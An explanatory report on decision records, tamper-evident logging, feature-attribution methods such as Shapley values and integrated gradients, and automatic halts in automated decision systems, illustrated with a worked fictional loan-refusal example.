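# Decision records, feature-attribution logs and automatic halts in deployed decision systems

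## How an automated decision is made, and where it can be recorded, explained or stopped

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions that people used to make case by case, such as whether a bank makes a loan, whether a benefits office pays a claim, whether a patient gets a referral, or when a car brakes. In many of these systems, nobody reviews each case before the decision takes effect. If someone later disputes a decision, the organisation responsible has to work out what the system did and why, and it may not have kept the information it needs to do so.

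Engineers and regulators have proposed three technical measures for automated decision systems. A decision record stores enough data to reconstruct a single decision. An attribution log stores, for each decision, a number for each input's share in the output. A halt is an automatic stop when a case falls outside the limits within which the developers built and tested the system.

Each measure acts on particular parts of a decision system. Consumer lending illustrates these parts well because lenders have automated so much of it. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the loans enabled by the American lending marketplace Upstart needed no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

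### One loan application, from form to letter

Suppose someone asks an online lender for $8,000. The case is fictional, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

The lender's software starts by reading the application form and requesting a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing and payment histories. Either source can contain mistakes, and the lender has no control over those in the bureau's report.

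The software then turns this raw material into features, the input variables that the model uses. The model here has three, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- u: high card utilisation, meaning that the applicant has used up most of the limit on their credit cards
- d: a late payment in the past year
- t: a short credit file, meaning that the bureau's history of the applicant does not go back far

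Before any model ran, somebody at the lender had to judge how much utilisation counts as "high" and what counts as "short".

From the features the model computes a risk score, where a higher number means a riskier borrower:

score = 10 + 20u + 15d + 10(u × t)

The last term is an interaction. A short file adds ten points only if utilisation is also high. This applicant has all three features and scores 10 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 55.

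A score is not yet a decision. The lender has set a threshold and refuses any application that scores above 40, so 55 leads to a refusal. With three yes/no features there are only eight possible applicants:

| u | d | t | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | loan |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | loan |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | loan |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | loan |
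| 1 | 1 | 0 | 45 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 55 | refusal |

The lender refuses exactly those people who have both high utilisation and a late payment. A short file changes the score in some rows but never changes the outcome.

The system also applies business rules, which are fixed instructions such as "refuse anyone under 18" or "send any request above $25,000 to a loan officer". Neither applies here, but a rule can override the decision the score would have led to. US banking agencies distinguish models from rules in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates, and it excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. Someone who reviewed only the lender's model would therefore miss every refusal that came from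 a rule.

The next step, in some systems, is human review. Some card issuers automate nearly every decision, while others automate only the clear acceptances and refusals and leave marginal cases to staff. The lender in this example sends a case to a loan officer only if a rule requires it, the system halts or the applicant asks for a review, so nobody has looked at this application when the refusal goes out.

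Finally, the applicant receives a letter with reason codes, standard phrases naming the factors that counted against them. US law requires such reasons. To write them, a creditor must understand where its information came from and how it assessed that information, as the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (2023) points out.

That is harder than it sounds, because the lender may not run the whole chain. The bureau supplies the report, a vendor may supply the model, and a cloud company may host it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes AI-assisted decisions in general as chains of models, data sources, rules and human interventions that different organisations often control. The lender may also replace the formula with an agent, a system in which a language model takes several steps,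 calling tools and reading the results, before producing a decision. Two applications may then pass through different steps.

### Where the three measures act

A decision record covers every step of the decision. For this applicant, it would contain the bureau report as it arrived, the three feature values, the model version, the score, the threshold in force that day, the rules that the software checked and a note that no officer intervened. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a format for such records. It explains that these items are rarely stored together because the software that runs models, the software that applies rules and the software that monitors the infrastructure each produce their own logs, and nothing requires those logs to be combined into one entry per decision.

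Versions and thresholds matter more than they seem to. If the lender raised its threshold to 60 next month, a score of 55 would lead to a loan, and an employee who had only the inputs and the score could not work out why the lender refused this applicant. Jankov and Piernot note that companies that plug an outside AI service into their own software often log the inputs and outputs but not the versions and thresholds.

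An attribution log covers only the model's score. The entry for this applicant would give a number of points to each of u, d and t. Attribution methods differ in how they divide the ten points from the interaction between u and t. The log does not cover the rules, so if the lender had refused someone for being 17, that person's attributions would still describe a score that had nothing to do with the refusal.

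Halts can act in several places, including before the model runs. Suppose a person moved to the country last month and has never had a credit card or a loan there. Their features are u = 0, d = 0 and t = 1, so they score 10, the lowest risk the formula can produce, and the lender makes the loan. The arithmetic is correct, but the score means very little if the lender built and tested its model only on people with some borrowing history. A decision record and an attribution log would both contain an accurate account of the loan, but they would not prevent it. A check that ran before the model could detect the empty file, stop the case and send it to a loan officer. The officer's review is the fallback, meaning whatever happens after a halt.

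A system's applicability limits are the range of cases for which its outputs are held to be reliable. For an automated vehicle, these limits are the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. A halt can also come after the score, for example when the model's confidence is low. It can also suspend the whole system, for example when the bureau changes its data format and every file suddenly appears empty. These halts reduce coverage, the share of cases the system decides by itself.

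### Tracing a decision and explaining it

Tracing a decision means establishing what happened. In this case, the bureau's report arrived, the software set u, d and t to 1, the current version of the model returned 55, the threshold was 40, and the refusal went out. Explaining the decision means establishing why those inputs led to that output. Utilisation added 20 points, the late payment added 15, and the combination of utilisation and the short file added another 10.

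In this example, reproducing the result and explaining it are nearly the same task, since anyone with the trace and the formula can do the sum. With a model that has thousands or millions of parameters, an engineer can feed the same inputs to the same version and get 55 again without learning why it is 55. Solozobov accepts this limit for his own format. The record allows a full reconstruction of the path to the decision if the system consists of rules, but for a machine-learning model it captures the inputs, the output and the authority under which the system acted, not the model's internal reasoning. With agents, a provider (the company that develops the system) can log a great deal and still be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined a contested decision, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

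An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is wrong. Suppose the bureau attached a stranger's late payment to the applicant's file. "Fifteen points for a late payment" correctly explains the score, but the decision is wrong because the applicant would score 40 and get the loan without that payment. To find the mistake, someone has to trace the feature back to its source.

"Why" is also ambiguous, because explaining the score is different from explaining the refusal. The short credit file helps explain why the score is 55 and not 45, but it doesn't explain the refusal, since the lender would also have refused at 45. A letter that listed "short credit file" among its reasons would be right about the score but could mislead the applicant about what to change.

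The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" have no consistent meaning in this field. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework, connects transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability with "why". Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, use the last two terms the opposite way round and acknowledge the difference in a footnote. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) puts both under "explainability", which it defines by whether a given human audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. A reader who finds either word in a law or contract should check which meaning the drafters intended.

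Explanations also differ in scope. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines a local explanation as one that interprets an individual prediction, and a global explanation as one that captures how the model behaves across all its outputs. For the loan model, a local explanation covers the bottom row of the table and a global explanation covers the whole table. A real model's table would be too large to print, since thirty yes/no features already give more than a billion rows. A global explanation of a real model is therefore always a summary, and it can be accurate overall but wrong about a particular applicant.

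### Who asks, and for what

The applicant wants to know whether the data were right and what would have changed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that an explanation of what would have changed the decision may suit a layperson better than a technical account. In this case, paying down the cards would lower the score to 25, which is low enough for the loan. Waiting until the late payment is more than a year old would lower it to 40, which is just low enough.

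The operator, here the lender's staff, wants to know whether the system is working today, when to overrule it and what broke when it fails. Most logs are kept for this purpose, and they can be complete enough for debugging but lack information that other people need. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. The paper favours separate views for separate audiences, all linked to the same identifier so that a later explanation stays tied to the event it describes.

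An auditor is more interested in the process that produced a refusal, and thousands like it, than in the refusal itself. The auditor checks whether the right data was available, whether the model was fit for this purpose, and whether staff overruled it only when the conditions for doing so were met. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that many existing logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to answer these questions. The auditor also needs a global explanation, or at least test results for the whole model, which the applicant mostly does not need.

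After a vehicle or a robot has hurt someone, accident investigators need a timeline. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that grades robots on how well they serve these investigators. At level 2, the robot keeps a time-stamped log of its sensor inputs, the commands it received and its movements. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues observe that moving from level 3 to level 4, from tracing decisions to explaining them, requires access to internal processes of the control system that outsiders cannot normally reach.

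### Four views of what to rely on

People who want accountability for automated decisions disagree about where the effort should go. Their positions overlap, and a lender could act on several at once, but each would take money and staff time from the others.

- Keep a full record. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organisations to keep relevant records across the entire process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions, because the trouble often starts outside the model.
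- Log the influential features. On this view the lender should store attributions with every decision, so that applicants and staff can learn which factors drove it.
- Halt outside the limits. A system that meets conditions it was not built or tested for should stop and hand the case to a person or to some other safe fallback.
- Use simple models, or judge by tested results. Some would have the lender choose a model that people can read directly, as the ICO advises where the application allows it, while others would accept an opaque model if its predictions hold up against what borrowers later do.

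## The case for keeping a record from which each decision can be rebuilt

People who want full decision records point out that a reviewer can catch many bad decisions without understanding the model, whether it is a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of parameters. In the case of the refused loan application, a reviewer can find a stranger's late payment in the file by comparing the stored report with the applicant's own bank statements. If an employee edited the score afterwards, the stored score will not match the one the software returns when the reviewer runs it again. If the lender accepted someone else with the same three features on the same day, the two records will differ only in their outcomes.

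In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) built a legal standard called procedural regularity on this idea. An organisation meets it if it applied the same policy to every case, fixed and recorded that policy before knowing whom it would affect, made each decision reproducible from the policy and the inputs, and let no interested party control any random choices. They doubt that publishing source code would achieve as much. Most people cannot read code, and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the developers trained the model but not the resulting decision rule. Even someone who understood the code perfectly could not tell whether the organisation had used it in their case.

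Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery through which the US State Department awards 50,000 residence visas a year. In the 2012 round, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. The software also took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have produced different winners and nobody could check the first. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department generate all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, chosen in a way the department cannot control. Anyone with that value could then repeat the draw.

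Decisions often involve several organisations, and *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) extends the argument to those cases. It proposes recording the data used in a decision, the decision itself and its consequences, so that an investigator can find where something went wrong and who was responsible. These records can also clear an organisation that acted properly.

Cobbe and colleagues take their idea of recording the whole process from English administrative law, which courts apply when they review government decisions. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people running a system do not think to record what a reviewer will need. There is some evidence of such gaps in practice. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing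 site GitHub that showed some concern for responsible AI, and found that developers did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explanation. However, public code is an imperfect guide to what banks and benefits offices do.

Procedural regularity does not stop an organisation from applying a bad policy consistently, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017) replies to their article in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. A lender could keep flawless records and still refuse one group far more often than another. The records would help an auditor notice this only if somebody had also recorded each applicant's group.

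### What the record has to contain

For the fictional applicant, a usable record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Decision 48,213; 12 March 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Input snapshot | Application form for $8,000; complete bureau report as it arrived |
| Feature definitions | Version 5: "high" utilisation is above 80% of the limit; a "short" file is under two years |
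| Features | u = 1, d = 1, t = 1 |
| Model | Version 7 |
| Score | 55 |
| Threshold | 40, in force since 1 February 2026 |
| Rules | Rule set 12: under 18, no; above $25,000, no |
| Outcome | Refusal |
| Human override | None |
| Link | Digital fingerprint of decision 48,212 |
| Signature | Lender's digital signature over everything above |

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) gives a similar list for a different field, scientific experiments in which a model chooses the next step. It recommends recording the model version, the exact input, the state of any preprocessing, the model's settings and confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed.

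Omitting the model version from a record is as harmful as omitting the threshold, and it can also hide tampering. Suppose version 7 of the lender's model gave a late payment 15 points and version 8, the current one, gives it 5. An investigator who finds no version in the record runs the current model on the stored features and gets 10 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 45, but the recorded score is 55. The investigator can't tell whether the lender changed its model or somebody altered the score or the features.

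Corrected data causes a subtler problem when the record contains only a reference to the applicant's bureau file. Suppose the bureau deletes the stranger's late payment in April. Anyone who rebuilds the decision from the corrected file gets d = 0 and a score of 40, which means a loan, so the lender appears to have broken its own rule in March. With a snapshot of the original report, the investigator can reproduce the score of 55, compare the two versions of the file and trace the mistake to the bureau. Kroll and colleagues point out more generally that a program which reads from a rapidly changing database may behave differently from one run to the next. They recommend treating everything the program takes from its surroundings as an input and storing it.

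Storing whole credit reports creates privacy problems, which an organisation can reduce by storing a digital fingerprint of each input instead. An auditor can then confirm that a given document is the one the system used but, as Solozobov acknowledges, cannot learn what was in it if the organisation has erased the original. Encrypting the inputs and leaving the key with a trusted party keeps reconstruction possible.

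In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) worked with the ICO to test how far such a record could answer people's questions about a loan system. The software automatically refused applications if the estimated chance of default was above 50%, approved them if it was no more than 20%, and sent the rest to a loan officer. In workshops, the team identified thirteen kinds of question, including where the data came from, whether it was up to date, whether a person took part and who selected the training data. They then built a prototype that wrote answers from the stored records.

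The project shows that software can produce such answers, but it does not show that applicants benefit much from them, because the applications were fictitious and the team simulated the loan officer. Some of the thirteen questions also concern more than the single decision. To answer "What is the process for choosing the threshold value?", the lender would need minutes or memos from whoever set the threshold, the sort of organisational record that Cobbe and colleagues want kept.

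### Following the data backwards and forwards

A table like the one above is enough when one organisation handles every step. When data passes through several organisations, Huynh and colleagues, like many others, use a provenance graph, a network diagram of where each piece of data came from. The usual format is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. It describes how a piece of data "was created and what influenced its production" (*Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, a demonstration website).

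PROV has three kinds of node. Entities are things such as the bureau report, the features, the score and the refusal. Activities are the steps that use and produce them, such as computing the features or checking the threshold. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible, so the term covers more than language models that call tools. An investigator would start at the refusal and follow the arrows between nodes to the threshold check that generated it, then to the score and threshold that the check used, then to the scoring step, the model and the features, and finally to the report and the bureau. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) applies the same kind of backward search to language-model agents, to trace a surprising decision to the prompt and response behind it.

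The lender can also trace the graph from data to decisions. If the bureau announces that a batch of its files was faulty, the lender can list every decision that used them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a faulty sensor whose reading sets off a series of failures so distant in time and place that nobody connects them to the sensor. They also suggest using the records to prevent harm, for instance by blocking data that has expired or that came through an unreliable source.

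This only works if every organisation along the way keeps compatible records. The evidence on real systems is thin. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which studies the social network's published code, observes that earlier research describes what ought to be traceable but does not map where tracing fails in a very large platform's recommendation system. PROV also lacks a place to record the quality of a decision or a human override, as Solozobov notes.

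### Making later changes visible

A record is poor evidence if its owner can rewrite it without being detected. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs can be altered like any other file, and that intruders commonly alter them to cover their tracks. Several techniques make such changes detectable, and most of them use a hash, a short value that a standard formula computes from any piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash.

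In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If an employee changes the score in decision 48,213 from 55 to 35, the record no longer matches its hash or the link stored in decision 48,214. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every later hash. A lender that controls the whole log could do this, so the chain proves little to outsiders unless the lender regularly deposits the latest hash with somebody else. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes open-source software of this type. In its developers' tests, the software detected every change they made to the log, across four types of tampering, and added tens of microseconds per entry.

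Checking one record against a long chain means working through many others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, and so on until a single hash, the root, covers everything. With eight records, someone who has the root can verify the third using three other hashes: those of the fourth record, the first pair, and records five to eight together. With a million records, it takes about twenty. An applicant could therefore confirm that their record is in the log without seeing anyone else's.

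In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed a different threat, an intruder who takes over the logging computer. In their design, the computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then uses a one-way formula to turn that key into the next one and deletes the old one. A trusted party elsewhere keeps the starting key. An intruder who breaks in at three o'clock obtains the three o'clock key but cannot work backwards to the morning's keys, so any change to the morning's entries will show up when the trusted party checks them. This property is called forward integrity. As Solozobov explains, it cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones after the break-in.

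All of these methods protect a record only once it exists, so a dishonest operator could still run one model and log another. Trusted hardware is meant to prevent this. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and can certify to outsiders which program is running there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft cloud service that runs a language model this way and publishes which versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt it has approved.

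*A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions* (Wenzel, Alam and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to document the whole path from training to decision, and tests the approach on an app that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Training takes place inside the sealed area and produces a signed document listing the data, settings, software versions, test results and a hash of the finished model. Each later decision produces a second signed document with the input, output, threshold, time and a link to the training document. The key that signs the training document comes from a separate service, which releases it only to the approved program.

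If somebody swaps the model between training and use, or replaces a decision on its way to the user, the signatures no longer match. But training a simple version of the app took 157 times as long as in an ordinary software container, although startup accounted for nearly all of that time.

Kroll and colleagues describe a method for lenders that want to keep their formula secret. The lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, which, like a sealed envelope, fixes the formula without revealing it. It does the same for each applicant's inputs and outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed formula, applied to those inputs, gives that outcome, without revealing any of the three. If an applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments, and a lender that cannot do so has at least shown that it misbehaved.

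### What a sealed record cannot prove

None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. The stranger's late payment would go into the snapshot, the hash chain and the signed document like any correct entry, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the lender had applied its formula to it properly. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their redesign of the visa lottery, where an official could enter invented applicants and give any winning places to friends. Preventing this requires further techniques from secure voting. Wenzel and colleagues concede that their documents do not reveal whether somebody poisoned the training data beforehand, although they name the dataset, which helps a later investigation.

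Entries about what people did are especially hard to check. If a loan officer overrules the system and types "income verified by phone", the signature proves only that those words went into the record. Solozobov's format includes the time an officer took to respond, because a very short time may suggest that the officer approved the case without reading it, but he regards measuring the quality of human oversight as an unsolved problem. The log can also be incomplete, because sequence numbers reveal deleted records but not decisions that were never logged.

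### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov's format, the Decision Event Schema, tries to fit most of this into a single entry per decision. It has six groups of fields:

- the inputs, with their sources and versions
- the model, the rules and the output
- the other systems that supplied or will use the decision
- the system's confidence and the quality of the data
- any human override
- the time, the sequence number and the hash chain

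If a person overrode the outcome, the entry is valid only if it contains the original output, the new one, a pseudonym for that person and a reason for the change. Nobody may edit an entry after the system has sealed it, so later information goes into a new entry linked to the old one.

Solozobov compared his schema with more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered models, rules, connections between systems and governance information together. The closest was the log of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking rules. It stores the rule version, the input and the result, but has no fields for the model, human overrides or a hash chain. Solozobov took some of his criteria from his own earlier framework, so the comparison was likely to favor his schema. But it is easy to verify that the Open Policy Agent log lacks these fields, and a lender that relied on that log alone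 could not rebuild the refusal.

The schema has three tiers because storing everything about every decision would overwhelm fast systems. He estimates that a lightweight entry takes 200 to 500 bytes, a sampled one 2 to 5 kilobytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. Only ten fields are compulsory in all three tiers, and they do not include the inputs, the model version or the score. Nobody could rebuild the refused applicant's decision from a lightweight entry. It would establish only that the lender's system refused an application at 14:03 without human involvement, and that nobody has changed the entry since.

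The choice of tier therefore largely determines whether the record does what its supporters promise. Solozobov suggests lightweight entries for routine cases and fuller ones for risky or doubtful cases, with at least the middle tier for every decision by a system that EU law classes as high-risk. But if a lender chose the tier by risk score, it would keep the least information about the newcomer in the loan example, who scored 10, the lowest possible risk, even though the empty credit file made that score the least meaningful.

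Solozobov also acknowledges that a good format does not guarantee good use. Organisations can fill in every field to satisfy an auditor and never look at the results, and he expects this to happen with his own schema as with any other.

Standards bodies are working on the same problem. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems in general, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

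### Recorders in automated vehicles

Keeping one entry per decision makes sense for loans but not for a car, which adjusts its steering and speed many times a second. Solozobov excludes such continuous control systems from his schema. Vehicle regulators instead require records of particular events. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help, requires a "data storage system for automated driving". This adds an entry when the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision, and when a serious fault occurs. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver taking hold of the wheel.

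The main purpose of a car's event record is to establish whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment, which police and insurers often ask first after a crash. A short list of events can settle that, but it cannot show what the car's sensors detected or why the software braked late. Investigators who want to know that need the manufacturer's own data.

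## The case for logging which inputs drove each decision

The decision record for the fictional loan shows that the applicant scored 55 and the threshold was 40, but not how much each part of the applicant's file contributed to the score. Supporters of attribution logs think a refused applicant needs this information to check whether those parts of the file are correct and to decide what to work on. They think the lender needs it too, because storing the contributions for every decision lets its staff notice a feature with an implausibly large influence, or one whose influence has changed since the model went into use.

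US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and lenders had a method for finding those reasons before they started using machine learning.

### Reasons from a scorecard

A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic and adds them up to produce a score. To find the reasons for a low score, the lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with the maximum, then ranks the shortfalls. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the credit bureau Equifax, calls this rule "points below maximum" and describes it as an industry standard. Even someone who scores above 800 may receive negative reason codes, which show where they just missed the maximum, according to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*

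In the loan example a higher score means more risk, so the equivalent is to rank features by the points they added. Suppose the formula had no interaction and was 10 + 20u + 15d. The refused applicant would score 45, with 20 points from utilisation and 15 from the late payment. Those 35 points are the whole difference between 45 and the lowest possible score of 10, and this is the only reasonable way to divide them.

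US regulators accept a slightly different comparison. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the lending rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. McBurnett and colleagues would exclude any explanation that uses other consumers' data, as both of the CFPB's examples do.

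All of these rules assume that each factor has points of its own, which is no longer true once a model contains interactions.

### Dividing the points that two features add together

The real loan formula adds ten points when high utilisation and a short file occur together. Neither feature alone accounts for these points, and simple ways of assigning them fail. The difference to explain is the 45 points between the baseline score of 10 (u = d = t = 0) and the applicant's score of 55.

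| Feature | Points lost if only this feature is removed from the applicant | Points gained if only this feature is added to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 30 | 20 |
| Late payment | 15 | 15 |
| Short file | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 35 |

Removing features one at a time counts the ten points twice, and adding them one at a time misses the ten points altogether.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) address this problem for the American bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. For two interacting features, they average the two columns. Utilisation gets 25 points, the late payment 15 and the short file 5, for a total of 45. They show that this average is a special case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share the gains of a game among cooperating players.

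For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Here, v(S) is the score of an imaginary applicant who has the real applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline values for all the others. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i switches from the baseline to the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

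The orderings make the calculation easy to check. With three features there are six:

| Order of switching | Utilisation | Late payment | Short file |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, d, t | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| u, t, d | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| d, u, t | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| d, t, u | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| t, u, d | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| t, d, u | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 15 | 5 |

Whichever of u and t switches last gets the ten points, so over all the orderings they share them equally.

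The Shapley value owes much of its popularity to a theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee that named the approach SHAP. The theorem concerns methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature. Only one such method has all three of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers add up to the output. Here 10 + 25 + 15 + 5 = 55.
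- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets zero. An applicant with no late payment gets no points for one.
- Consistency: if the lender changes the model so that a feature matters more, or just as much, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

The theorem does not settle which baseline to use, and a different baseline gives different numbers.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 card customers, using ten features and a neural network that estimated each customer's chance of default. The bank would refuse anyone above 25%. One refused applicant had an estimated chance of 29%, compared with 1.6% for the reference case. The age of the applicant's credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap, and the number of recent credit inquiries for 31%. These shares were measured in log odds, a scale on which such models usually add up their inputs.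 A second count of inquiries, over 24 months, accounted for only 6%, even though the applicant differed more from the reference case on that count. Nair and colleagues suspected this was because the two counts overlap heavily. When they merged overlapping features into five groups, inquiries as a whole accounted for 36%. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

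### From the log to the letter

For the refused applicant, the entry in the attribution log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 48,213 |
| Output explained | Risk score from model version 7 |
| Method | Exact Shapley values |
| Baseline | u = 0, d = 0, t = 0; score 10 |
| High utilisation | +25 |
| Late payment | +15 |
| Short file | +5 |
| Sum check | 10 + 25 + 15 + 5 = 55 |
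| Phrase table | Version 3 |
| Reasons sent | High utilisation, late payment |

The entry has to include the method and the baseline because "+25" has no meaning without them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions, and most of it applies equally well to a lender's log. It covers the exact output, the definition of each feature, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, and the number of samples and random seeds if the method uses sampling. Their example report for a credit model also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, which affects how the method divides points between them. Most of these items are the same for every applicant, so the lender could store them once for each model version.

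To write the letter, the software needs a table that links each feature to a standard phrase. FICO publishes such phrases for its credit scores, which many American lenders use. FICO (2025) gives the code 07 to "Account payment history is too new to rate", which would suit the short file. Xactus' *FICO Classic Reason Codes* (2025), a reseller's summary, lists 02 for the level of delinquency and 10 for the proportion of balances to credit limits. The software sorts the features by contribution, discards those that helped the applicant, merges any that share a phrase and prints the top phrases.

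The lender still has to decide where the list of reasons ends. The CFPB's commentary requires a lender to give every principal reason, but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The letter need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In the loan example, the lender could argue that the short file is not a principal reason because it accounts for only 5 points out of 45. Leaving it off the list would be right, because it did not affect the outcome, but the lender could not tell that from the 5 points.

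If a business rule caused the refusal, the attributions do not matter, and the commentary requires the lender to name the factor that triggered the rule.

### Three other ways to compute attributions

Calculating Shapley values directly from the formula becomes slow as the number of features grows, so a lender might instead train a second, simpler model to imitate the complex one and take the reasons from that. McBurnett and colleagues tested this with a neural network and a simple regression model that used the same 30 features. For 95% of consumers, the two models gave different reasons or put them in a different order. One consumer had lost the most points in the network because of debts in collection, but the simple model named card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four reasons. The network was Equifax's own product, and the 95% includes cases in which only the order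 changed, but the test still shows the danger of taking reasons from a model that did not make the decision.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", also uses a simple imitation, but only of the model's behaviour near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Generate many variations on the applicant's features.
2. Run the model on each variation.
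3. Give each variation z a weight w(z), which is larger the closer z is to the applicant.
4. Find the linear formula g that minimises Σ w(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the model.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. The loan example has only eight possible applicants. If all eight get equal weight, the coefficients are 25, 15 and 5, the same as the Shapley values. If only the applicant and the three closest neighbours count, they are 30, 15 and 10. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of weights. With more features it also depends on chance, because the software can try only a random sample of variations, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusals because the refused applicant may be far from anyone the lender would accept, and a formula that fits well near the applicant may fit badly across that distance.

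Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x, measures at each point how steeply the output rises with each feature, and averages the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

If the three loan features could take any value between 0 and 1, they would all equal α at a point α of the way along the line. The slope for utilisation there is 20 + 10α, which averages 25 over the whole line. The slope for the short file is 10α, which averages 5, and the slope for the late payment is always 15. These averages match the Shapley values because the only interaction in the formula is a simple product. On real models the two methods usually differ.

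Averaging the slope along the line matters because many effects level off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0 and a case at x = 1. The feature raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a method based only on that slope would rate the feature as almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients attributes the full 0.993 to it.

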